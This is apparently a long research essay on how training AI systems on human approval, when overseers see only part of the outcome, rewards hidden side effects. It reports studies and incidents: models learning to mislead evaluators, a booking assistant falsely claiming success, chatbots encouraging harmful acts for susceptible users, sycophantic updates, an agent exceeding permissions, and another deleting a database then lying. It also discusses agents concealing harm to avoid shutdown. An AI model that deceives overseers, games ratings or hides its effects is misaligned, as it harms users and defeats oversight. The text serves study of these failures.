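Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J, so the agent's advantage disappears, if the human knows exactly which policy the agent follows and reasons perfectly about what they see. Suppose the robot dumps the solvent in 30% of its quick jobs and the overseer knows this. The overseer gives every quick job 9 − 20 × 0.3 = 3, which is 14 points too high for each job with dumping and 6 points too low for each job without it. These errors cancel out on average, since 0.3 × 14 = 0.7 × 6. If the robot starts to dump the solvent every time, the overseer knows that too and gives quick jobs −11.

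The authors call this case unrealistic. People who rate an agent during training don't know its exact policy, which is still changing. Knowing how such agents generally behave doesn't help if the raters can't see what this one did. In an example that Emmons gave Filan, a robot goes into a room without a camera. The human may know precisely how often robots misbehave in there, but will give this one the same rating whatever it did.

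The human's beliefs and the agent's policy also affect each other. Filan said that a human who thinks deception is 80% likely will get an agent that overjustifies, and one who thinks it 1% likely will get an agent that deceives, so both are wrong. Emmons said that a human could therefore do better by choosing strategically how suspicious to be. The workshop overseer might decide to treat half of all quick finishes as dumping and trust every slow one. The robot would then use the drum, but on days when the drum was right beside it, the robot would have to dawdle to look honest, which would waste 2 points.

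Sometimes no way of rating what the overseer sees can make the drum the robot's best choice. Suppose the overseer sees only the floor and not the clock, and that carrying solvent to the drum occasionally leaves a drip. If clean floors get higher ratings than floors with drips, using the drain scores best because it never leaves a drip. If floors with drips get higher ratings, the robot scores best by spilling solvent on purpose. If both get the same rating, the robot has no reason to choose the drum over the drain or a deliberate spill. Lang and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that the problem doesn't depend on their particular assumptions about how people choose.

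### What the model leaves out

Most of the model's assumptions about the human are favorable. It assumes one person with fixed values who can judge any run they fully see, and whose mistakes follow a simple formula. The researchers expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

The belief B is the least realistic part of the model. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) acknowledges that nobody assigns probabilities to every possible history of a computer. It proposes that people think in terms of features, such as whether the software works, and believe each feature to be present to some degree. This account also covers a person who sees everything but can't judge it, such as someone reading a mathematical proof that is beyond them. Li and colleagues object that beliefs that a researcher must specify by hand don't carry over to open-ended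 tasks. A threshold like 5/6 therefore shows the direction of the incentive, but no developer could determine it for a real log with thousands of lines.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which human raters' beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected which behaviour they preferred, and simple priming could change those beliefs. Because the study concerned beliefs about abilities, it supports the role of B only indirectly. Still, if raters' suspicions are as easy to change, two groups given different instructions could train the same robot differently, one to use the drum and the other to use the drain.

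The agent in the model can't improve its rating by what it tells the human, because what the human sees depends only on the state of the world. Lang and colleagues exclude cases such as an AI system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures them that the value is rising. *RLHS* (2025) adds that the model leaves out effects on the human after the interaction ends. A longer run could include later harm, such as that from solvent in a drain, which may take months to reach a well, but neither installation example does.

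The theorem also describes the result of training with unlimited comparisons and a perfect search for the best policy. A real agent may never find the command that hides its errors. Lang notes in a footnote to the *When Your AIs Deceive You* post that a reward model which scores each state separately might not be able to represent G_obs, though he doubts that this changes the basic picture. Emmons thought such a model might sometimes do better, by learning that the human likes a clean house and doesn't care for the display with the broom.

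Lang and colleagues extend the result to direct preference optimisation, which trains on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Emmons told Filan that the proof probably doesn't depend on RLHF, and that he expected the same trade-off wherever a process maximises how good the human believes things to be. Someone who hired whichever of ten cleaning robots left the best-looking workshop would face this trade-off too, even if no robot had ever received a rating.

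## Why do side effects that nobody perceives go unpenalised?

An overseer, however suspicious, will give the same rating to two jobs that look the same, even if one of them contaminated a well. A penalty for unseen harm therefore has to come from something other than the overseer's rating. What could supply it depends on what the agent knows and why people miss the harm.

### What the agent knows and why people miss it

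An agent may hide a harm, for example by discarding an error message, which is a form of deceptive inflation. It may also know about a harm and not mention it, because nobody asked and reporting it earns no reward. Or it may not know about the harm, as when a robot's map wrongly shows the drain leading to a treatment tank.

An overseer who knew everything the robot knows would notice the hidden harm and the unmentioned one, but only an overseer with all the facts would notice the one the robot doesn't know about. Training on actual approval gives the robot no reason to discover that harm. Inspecting the pipe lowers its score by half a point, so a robot that inspects the pipe and then uses the drain anyway gets 8.5 instead of 9.

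*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes mishaps, many of which happened because the agent lacked relevant knowledge. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. Another, in South Korea, mistook a sleeping woman's hair for dust. The paper gives three reasons why an agent may lack this knowledge: designers can't list every side effect in advance, the agent may work somewhere different from where they tested it, and people's preferences are hard to encode.

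Observing an effect is different from recognising that it is bad. A robot may detect that it scratched a wall without having any information that people mind scratches. An informed overseer would catch the problem, because they would know what the robot observed and could judge the scratch to be bad.

An agent can learn to avoid side effects it never observes, as long as somebody else observes them. In one approach that Saisubramanian and colleagues describe, the agent receives only a penalty and learns which conditions trigger it. If somebody notices that a self-driving car is splashing pedestrians and penalises it, the car could learn to slow down for puddles without detecting the pedestrians itself.

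People can miss an effect for several reasons, and these call for different information.

| Why people miss it | Example | What an informed overseer would need |
|---|---|---|
| It is out of sight | Solvent goes down a covered drain | A report or a sensor reading |
| It is delayed | Solvent reaches a well months after the rating | A forecast |
| It is diffuse | Vapour slightly raises everyone's risk of illness | The total harm across the town |
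| It is beyond their understanding | Solvent sets off a reaction that only a specialist could follow | An explanation they can follow |

Informed approval works best for effects that are merely out of sight, because learning one fact is enough to change the rater's judgement. It can also account for delayed effects if the agent can share a forecast. Diffuse harm is harder to notice, even for someone looking in the right place. If vapour gives each of 100,000 people a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal illness, one death is expected, but no one could trace it to the robot.

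Informed approval covers harm beyond people's understanding only by definition, because it assumes an understanding that an actual overseer may never reach.

### From neglect to active harm

Leaving harmful side effects out of the rating often gives the agent a reason to cause them. Avoiding harm usually takes effort, and the agent can earn a higher rating by putting that effort into something the overseer sees.

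Suppose the robot has 10 units of effort to split between visible quality, x, and unseen care, y. The true value of its work is √x + √y, so each extra unit of effort on either one adds less than the last. The best split is 5 and 5, which gives a true value of 4.47. A robot rewarded only for √x spends all 10 units on visible quality. Its visible score rises 41%, from 2.24 to 3.16, while the true value falls 29%, from 4.47 to 3.16.

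The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved in 1991 that when a job has several parts, workers on incentive pay shift their effort from the parts that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang apply this result to AI agents in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026). They model an agent that responds partly to the evaluation and partly to what the human wants, and propose estimating the mix by comparing how the agent behaves with and without evaluation.

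In the workshop, an agent that responds only to what the human wants would weigh visible quality and unseen care equally. The more it responds to the evaluation instead, the less weight it gives to unseen care.

| Share of the agent's motivation that comes from the evaluation | Visible quality (x) | Unseen care (y) | Visible score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 50% | 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
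| 90% | 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.15 | 3.46 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Wang and Huang prove that some value is lost whenever the evaluation has any influence and leaves something out. They conclude that reward hacking is a structural feature of training rather than a bug that developers can fix. But the proof doesn't show that the loss is large. In the 50% row, the loss is only about 5%, so even partial concern for unseen care prevents most of the damage.

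They also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 things to check, counting each tool and each pair, and 20 tools give at least 210. A team that can run three checks per tool would cover at most 30 of the 55 and 60 of the 210. The share covered falls if the number of checks grows more slowly than the number of pairs. It is less clear whether the harm grows as fast as the number of unchecked interactions, since many of them may hardly matter.

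The argument also assumes that visible and unseen work compete for effort. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) notes that tasks can instead be complements, where effort on one makes the other easier. If the robot could dry the floor only by collecting the solvent in the drum, a reward for dry floors would also protect the well.

So far, the worst the robot can do is take no care. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a robot that can also run down things that were already there. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the robot's objective includes only J of them, with J smaller than L. Resources are limited, so past a certain point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

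"Consequences of Misaligned AI" first proves that if the state of the world settles down as the robot optimises, every attribute left out of the robot's objective ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were above that level, the robot could trade some of it for more of an attribute in its objective. The paper then proves that the person's utility eventually falls below any given level, provided the omitted attributes can fall far enough and any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or bad for the person. Diminishing returns are one way to meet the second condition.

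Suppose the workshop robot can remove filters and drip trays that are already installed. Each unit of protection it removes frees one unit of effort and causes 1 point of unseen damage. After removing 6 units, it has 16 units of effort for visible quality, so the visible score is √16 = 4 and the true value is 4 − 6 = −2. After removing 15, the visible score is 5 and the true value is −10. Each unit of protection removed raises the visible score, even though the damage itself earns the robot nothing.

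Without diminishing returns, the result may not hold. If each unit of effort were worth 1 point wherever the robot used it, moving a unit from protection to the task would lose 1 point and gain 1 point, so the total would stay at 10 however the robot divided its effort. Optimising an incomplete objective can also help at first. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a recommendation system optimises advertising revenue and engagement quality but ignores content diversity and community well-being, and total utility rises before it falls.

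Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. One is to require the robot to leave every unmentioned attribute as it found it, so that any gain on its objective is a real gain. For example, a robot that finds 1 unit of unseen care and has to leave it alone can put the other 9 into visible quality, for a true value of 3 + 1 = 4. They acknowledge that it is difficult to make a robot leave a large set of unlisted things unchanged.

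The other remedy is for the person to keep updating the objective to include whatever currently matters most. But in the model, the person sees the whole state of the world before each update, including the attributes missing from the objective. An overseer who can't see the solvent wouldn't know when to add the well to the objective.

### Would the human object if asked?

Designers could try to make an agent change as little as possible, regardless of what changes. Yudkowsky argued for this in *Low impact*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. People care about so many features of the world that any list of the important ones will leave some out. He hoped that "have fewer side effects" would be a simpler idea than "have no bad side effects", and so easier to teach or define.

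In the discussion below *Low impact*, Christiano objected that nobody needs to write such a list. The agent could avoid changing any variable if it predicts that the human would call the change problematic when asked. This is informed approval applied to one variable at a time. The overseer doesn't have to see the drain, because the robot only has to predict how the overseer would answer a question about solvent in the groundwater. The method could cover harms that the agent would otherwise hide or fail to mention, but not a leak that the agent doesn't know about.

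Christiano argued that this would work at least as well as a measure of impact. If the agent can learn which changes are big but not which are important, and 1% of big changes are important, it can still assign each big change a 1% chance of being important and act cautiously. Christiano also thought that learning had a better record than working things out by hand, and doubted that "low impact" had a clean definition.

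Yudkowsky answered that people can check only a limited number of changes. He imagined a team of ten, each able to do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day. That makes 440 checks a day, so if the agent ranks a catastrophic change thousandth on its list of worrying items, nobody will look at it. At Christiano's rate of 1%, a plan with 1,000 big changes would contain about 10 important ones, and a team that checked 440 at random would find only four or five. The agent could refuse to make any change that nobody had checked, but then it would get very little done.

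Yudkowsky also objected that a predictor trained on labelled examples may fail in unfamiliar cases. An unusual plan might fool the predictor, just as the right pattern of static can fool an image classifier, and an agent searching for plans that pass would tend to find such plans. He thought it would be safer to understand what the agent had learned to avoid. Christiano considered a similar change, from a weak agent proposing dumb plans to a smarter one whose plans might be optimised to look low-impact.

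They therefore largely agreed about how a learned predictor could fail, but disagreed about whether anyone could define impact well enough to do better. Yudkowsky's own entry lists many ways a definition could go wrong. An agent told to cure cancer with minimal impact might kill other people to keep the death rate constant. If the definition counts only foreseeable effects, an agent might be free to release poison as long as it doesn't know who will get hurt, which is the problem of diffuse harm again.

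### Penalties that need no human witness

Researchers have since defined several such penalties precisely enough to test. One of these, relative reachability, compares what the agent could still bring about after an action with what it could have brought about after doing nothing. Schimpf and Fluri explain in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* that breaking a vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, so the agent loses reward. The penalty is based on the average loss of reachability over all possible states. Solvent in a well would also be penalised, because the agent could no longer reach any state in which the well is clean.

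Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, looks at goals instead of states. Alex Turner, who developed it, told Filan on AXRP (2021) that it takes an incomplete goal, such as crossing a room, and subtracts a penalty for changes in what the agent is able to achieve. In a simple form,

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × average of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

R is the ordinary reward for taking action a in situation s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Q_i(s, a) is how well the agent could do on an extra goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The average is over all the extra goals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the formula uses absolute differences, the agent loses reward for gaining abilities as well as for losing them.

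Suppose the robot's ordinary reward is still the overseer's rating, 9 for the drain and 7 for the drum, and its only extra goal is supplying clean water from the well. It could earn 20 on this goal now, but nothing once the well is contaminated. If the robot thinks a leak has probability p, the drain's score falls to 9 − 20pλ. With λ at 1, the robot uses the drum when p is above 10%, as an informed overseer would want. This result depends on the extra goal and on the robot's belief about the leak.

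| Extra goal | Probability of a leak in the robot's model | Drain | Drum | The robot uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply clean water | 20% | 5 | 7 | Drum |
| Supply clean water | 0% | 9 | 7 | Drain |
| Polish the floor | 20% | 9 | 7 | Drain |
| Store more solvent, if using the drum takes up space worth 3 | 20% | 9 | 4 | Drain |

The penalty can work even if nobody sees the solvent, but only if the solvent matters in the robot's model. In *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), Turner conjectured that advanced agents could use randomly chosen goals, because resources and the ability to act help with almost any goal. He noted that the natural measure would be what humanity can achieve, and used the agent's own abilities as a stand-in. This stand-in works poorly in the workshop, because a poisoned well greatly reduces what the neighbour who drinks from it can do but hardly affects what a cleaning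 robot can do.

Victoria Krakovna, who helped develop relative reachability, told Filan in another AXRP (2021) interview that a side-effect measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. She cited Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People may not care if the water is ordinary, so whether the spill counts as a side effect depends on what they want from that water. Designers who pick clean water as the robot's extra goal have already used knowledge of what people want.

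Turner's tests don't show whether the method works when the agent's model is incomplete. His AUP agent avoided side effects such as breaking a vase or pushing a box irreversibly into a corner, but it planned using the simulator that ran the environment, so it could predict what each action would do. A version that learned from experience had trouble in two of the environments because it couldn't compare the results of waiting for more than one step.

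Schimpf and Fluri criticise both penalties for assuming that the agent can observe the environment completely, although AUP may need less than that if the agent can learn how well it could do on each goal. They also note that to count delayed effects, the agent has to simulate what happens after an action, and small errors build up as it looks further ahead. The solvent may take months to reach the well, so the agent would have to look much further ahead than it would for a vase dropped from a skyscraper, which breaks within seconds. The agent also has to learn what its actions do before the penalty works properly, and it could cause damage while learning.

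### What the agent expects people to find out

Turner's post also argues that AUP gives an agent an incentive to seek approval. An agent that has been switched off can't achieve any of its extra goals, so AUP penalises actions that change how likely people are to switch it off. If people commit to leaving the agent running unless they observe bad behaviour, the agent has a strong reason to avoid behaviour they would object to. Turner wrote that the agent would then do small amounts of harm only if it was "practically sure we won't find out".

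The penalty doesn't deter side effects that have no chance of being discovered. Suppose the overseer would switch the robot off on discovering the solvent in the drain, and being switched off would reduce what the robot can achieve by 30 points. If λ, the weight on this loss, is 1, the expected penalty outweighs the drain's 2-point advantage only if the chance of discovery is above 1 in 15. Making λ ten times larger lowers the threshold to 1 in 150, but no value of λ makes a difference if there is no chance of discovery. The incentive comes from actual approval, so it doesn't protect the well when the overseer can't discover the solvent, which is when the overseer most needs help.

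A penalty on impact can also give an agent new reasons to hide things, because people's reactions are part of its impact. Arbital gives the example of an agent told to paint cars pink, which might obscure people's vision so that they don't notice the new colour. Turner lists concealment among the ways to get around AUP, and suggests penalising any step that doesn't bring the agent closer to its main goal. This might stop a robot from going out of its way to cover up a spill, but it probably wouldn't penalise pouring solvent down the drain, since that is a quick way to finish the job.

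### An agent that can falsify the evidence

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, simulated an agent that can interfere with the evidence directly. In this small world, people ask for water and the agent has to bring it within two steps, though it can earn more by doing its own work. A separate measure scores how acceptable each action is, from 0 to 1. Actions that score below 0.5 are blocked if a better one is available.

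Balogh then gave the agent an extra action called "hide". It gives the same reward as the agent's highest-reward work and leaves any request unserved, but it also falsifies what a witness observes. In one version, the witness reports that everything is fine. In the other, the person waiting for water disappears from view one step before the deadline, so nobody records the failure to serve them.

Balogh compared two ways of scoring the actions. One, learned from the witness's reports, gave hiding a perfect score of 1. The agent hid at almost every step, and somebody was waiting about half the time. Harmful events occurred 0.264 times per step, 22 times the unavoidable level, while the reported rate was 0.000.

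The other measure tracked what happened to the person asking for water. Under its rules, a request that disappeared unserved was a failure, whether or not anyone had reported it. After a single example, it gave hiding a score of 0.2 when hiding would leave someone without water. The rate of harm stayed at the unavoidable level of 0.012, and no failures went unrecorded. It made no difference whether the agent learned the measure before or after gaining the ability to hide, though Balogh had expected the order to matter.

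Balogh gave the better measure a lot of help by supplying a model of the ordinary actions and a definition of harm that already covered disappearing requests. Even so, the experiment suggests a practical way to deal with the drain. The overseer could weigh the solvent before the job and the drum afterwards, and treat any missing solvent as dumped. The robot would then get a low rating for using the drain even though nobody had looked inside it.

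Balogh points out that this approach fails if the agent can fake the good outcome itself, such as the delivery of water. In the workshop, the robot could pour the solvent down the drain and top up the drum with water until the weights matched. In such cases, Balogh suggests relying on a signal from the person affected. Here that person is the neighbour who drinks from the well, and they may not notice anything for months.

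## Has the difference been exploited by trained models?

Balogh's agent falsified a witness's reports in a small world built for that purpose. Trained models have also misled real people, in one early case during an experiment that wasn't planned as a test of deception. In 2017, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind that included Christiano trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which looked better. OpenAI's post *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) describes how a robot that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hold its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The team dealt with this by adding lines that made depth easier to judge.

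The simulator recorded the hand's actual position, so its record can be used as a proxy for informed approval. The robot's only reward came from people's comparisons, so these almost certainly led to the trick. But we can't tell from one example how often such tricks arise.

The cause of misleading behavior is harder to establish in language models, because they learn from many sources, including much writing by people who bluff. A model that misleads people after training on approval might have misled them just as often before. To show that training on approval caused the behavior, researchers need to compare the model with the same model before that training, and ideally also with a copy trained the same way on a better reward.

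### Wrong answers that people approve

Wen, Zhong and colleagues made both comparisons in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). One task came from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes each time to decide which answer was correct. The other came from APPS, a set of programming problems. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program worked, and could run it on their own test cases.

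These verdicts are actual approval. On QuALITY, informed approval meant that the response matched the answer several readers had chosen with no time limit. On APPS, it meant that the program passed a full set of tests, 34 per problem on average.

The researchers trained two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters. For QuALITY, they tried one reward model based on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and another based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for APPS. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers instead rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the full set. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators.

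| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In all three cases, people approved the work more often although its correctness barely changed. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. Approval and overestimation rose together, as the formal model of partial observability predicts.

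The trained QuALITY model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and kept its arguments consistent. Before training, it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which evaluators noticed. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests but still got past the evaluator. The untrained model's program passed 58.3%, but its clear layout made its error easy to find.

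The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort doesn't explain their errors. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors after the model was trained, which means the result wasn't driven by a few gullible people.

For the second comparison, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for true correctness, and evaluators judged 160 of the questions, chosen at random. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. False approvals increased much less than they had under the approval-like rewards. This is the best evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, since the training method was the same.

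The control is harder to interpret on QuALITY than on APPS. Rewarding a model only for picking the right answer does not train it to argue well, and its explanations often left evaluators unsure. Some of the drop in false approvals may therefore come from poor writing. On APPS, the trained model's programs made evaluators more confident and better calibrated, but the original reward imitated how people check code, so the training did not use human approval directly.

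Giving raters more time didn't prevent the effect by itself. The judgements behind the first row came from people with no time limit, and the model trained on them still became better at misleading evaluators who had three minutes. A method for detecting deception from a model's internal activity had caught deliberately planted bad code almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on these programs. One possible explanation is that the model had learned which programs people accept, without representing anyone as deceived, though the experiment can't confirm this.

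### Users who reward harmful replies

The model in Wen's study had no information about individual evaluators, so it could learn only tricks that work on people in general. A chatbot that learns from its users' ratings often has some information about the person it is talking to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) investigated whether such a chatbot would learn to treat some users differently.

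The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, and used other language models to play its users. After each round of conversations, the model was trained on the ones that had received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This continued until the ratings stopped improving.

The task closest to the workshop was booking travel. When the assistant tried to make a booking, its tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. During training, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as though it had never tried, or to talk the user out of the trip. A fully informed traveller, who had seen the simulation's record of the failed booking, would not have approved of being told that the ticket was booked.

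Another task involved users who told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs. Williams and colleagues divided these users into a group who would reward encouragement and a group who would reward sound advice. Even when the first group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while still giving the others appropriate advice. The result held even when the descriptions didn't say that these users were gullible.

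Informed approval is less clearly defined in this case. Someone who asks for encouragement may already know what the drug will do to them and still want to hear that it's fine. More information wouldn't necessarily change their rating, for the reason Gabriel gave about informed preferences. Williams and colleagues used another language model to judge whether the reply was harmful, which is closer to an outsider's opinion than to the user's own informed opinion.

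The harm fell on so few people that it didn't show up in averages. When 2% of the users in training were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in ordinary safety data didn't help much, even when it made up to three quarters of the training data.

The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from falsely claiming success, but training still rewarded it for not mentioning the error. It then learned to steer users away from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

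These experiments show that training caused the behaviour, since the original model behaved well in most tasks and got worse as its ratings rose. The team saw similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version. However, the researchers wrote the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they acknowledge that some setups are unrealistic. The results therefore show that models can learn through training to exploit ratings that reward bad behaviour, even when such ratings are rare, but they don't measure how many real users give them.

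### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A case with real users came a few months later, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update finished rolling out on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An earlier company statement, reposted on OpenAI's forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

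Approval also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reaction. Even if thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had played no part in training, choosing the version users liked best would have favoured one that flattered them. Emmons expected this incentive from any process that maximises how good people believe things to be.

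The closest things to informed approval in this episode are OpenAI's own judgment after several days of wider use and its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. Many of the users who had liked the replies were never asked about them again.

The episode is stronger evidence about causes than an anecdote but weaker than an experiment. The timing fits and OpenAI had access to the training details, but the update also changed how the model handled memory and added more recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and described user feedback as "likely amplifying" the shift. It didn't report training a version with every change except the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which would have isolated the effect of that feedback.

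### How people rate conversations they may regret

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined whether real users' ratings favour potentially harmful conversations. They looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that might lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or take actions they wouldn't otherwise have chosen. They call this disempowerment potential. A language model classified the conversations so that nobody had to read private chats, and its severity ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time.

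Severe cases were rare among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Anthropic puts the rates at about 1 in 1,300 for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. In some severe cases, Claude confirmed a user's belief that people were conspiring against them. In others, it wrote messages to partners or relatives that users apparently sent word for word.

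The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations, collected over about a year, in which users had chosen to click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern changed when the conversation contained signs that the distortion had actually happened:

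| Kind of distortion | Ratings where it might happen | Ratings where it apparently did happen |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

The last column is a rough substitute for informed approval, because some of these users had found out how things turned out. People who had sent a message drafted by Claude came back to say that they regretted it or that it hadn't sounded like them. Those who had adopted a false belief usually went on believing it, so, like the workshop overseer who never hears about the drain, they had no reason to lower their rating.

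The comparison is partly circular, though. The classifier often used expressions of regret to identify distorted actions and value judgements, and people who say they regret a conversation are less likely to give it a thumbs-up. The ratings also covered whole conversations. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply, and Anthropic adds that people who leave ratings may not be typical of its users.

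The study shows that some real ratings would reward the wrong thing, but not that Claude learned this behaviour from them. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this second claim. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and picked the best using a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting more strongly for the reward model's preferences did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies.

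The bias in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings didn't fully carry over into a reward model of the kind developers use, but the reward model didn't correct the problem either. Potentially disempowering conversations became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model, its users or the kind of people leaving ratings had changed.

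### What software agents leave out of their reports

Agents that write code and carry out office work produce long records of what they did, and the person in charge often reads only the final summary. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model a few weeks before its planned release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also exceeded its permissions without checking back.

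OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, Sol, in November. According to the company's system card, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the two models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more often left out obstacles they knew about when reporting on their work.

Anyone who scores such a test has to know what the obstacle was, so they can judge the agent's report using information an ordinary user may not have. An agent that leaves out a known obstacle closely resembles the booking assistant that left out the error. But Williams and colleagues could watch this behavior develop as ratings rose, whereas OpenAI's results only compare finished models.

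Training on approval is only one possible explanation for the omissions. A reward for finishing tasks could also teach an agent to push past obstacles and say little about them, even if no human ever rated its reports. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) describes OpenAI's trade-off between making the shelved model more persistent on difficult tasks and keeping it within its authority.

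Test results like these may also understate the problem. In the same system card, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model reports more carefully when it suspects a test, it will leave out more in ordinary use than in tests.

None of these findings shows how often an agent causes a side effect and then leaves it out of its report. That is harder to measure than an omitted obstacle, because the tester has to know everything the agent changed. The study of 207 file-system incidents included only harm that somebody had noticed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite a news report of a coding agent that wiped a company's live database and then lied about it, but that case came to light because losing a database is hard to miss. They recommend checking agents' summaries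 against the raw logs of their actions. Testers could measure how often side effects go unreported by doing this in an environment that recorded every change.

### Tired overseers and the next round of training

Mitchell and colleagues are mainly concerned that people who supervise agents face so many requests for permission that they eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced developers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Wen's trained programs got past evaluators who took the same shortcut.

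The paper, published in August 2026, argues that this fatigue can feed back into training. A tired overseer approves quickly, perhaps because the agent's explanation reads smoothly. If developers treat that approval as a sign of success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make it harder for the next overseer to stay alert, so the approvals used in later training become even less reliable.

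In the workshop example, such a loop could change the robot's behaviour. Suppose the overseer checks the drain after a fraction a of jobs and rates a job −11 if there is solvent there. An unchecked job that uses the drain still gets 9, so the average rating for using the drain is 9 − 20a, while using the drum gets 7 whether or not the overseer checks. If the overseer checks 15% of jobs, the drain averages 6 and the robot uses the drum. If a smoother report leads the overseer to check only 5%, the drain averages 8 and the robot switches to it.

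In this example, the smoother report adds 2 points to the score of a robot that uses the drain and nothing to the score of one that uses the drum. Training would therefore reward reassuring reports most when the overseer most needs to look. In reality, honest agents would probably also benefit from smooth reports, since people like them, and this would make it harder to tell honest agents from dishonest ones.

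Mitchell and colleagues propose this loop as a possibility but did not test it. There is evidence for some of its parts, including that people prefer agreeable systems and that attention declines during long periods of supervision. Wen's results show that a model can learn to mislead people who are trying hard, so the problem doesn't require fatigue, though fatigue could make it worse. Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing for the whole loop by tracking whether an agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as its overseer shows signs of tiring.

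## Can informed approval be learned from ordinary approval?

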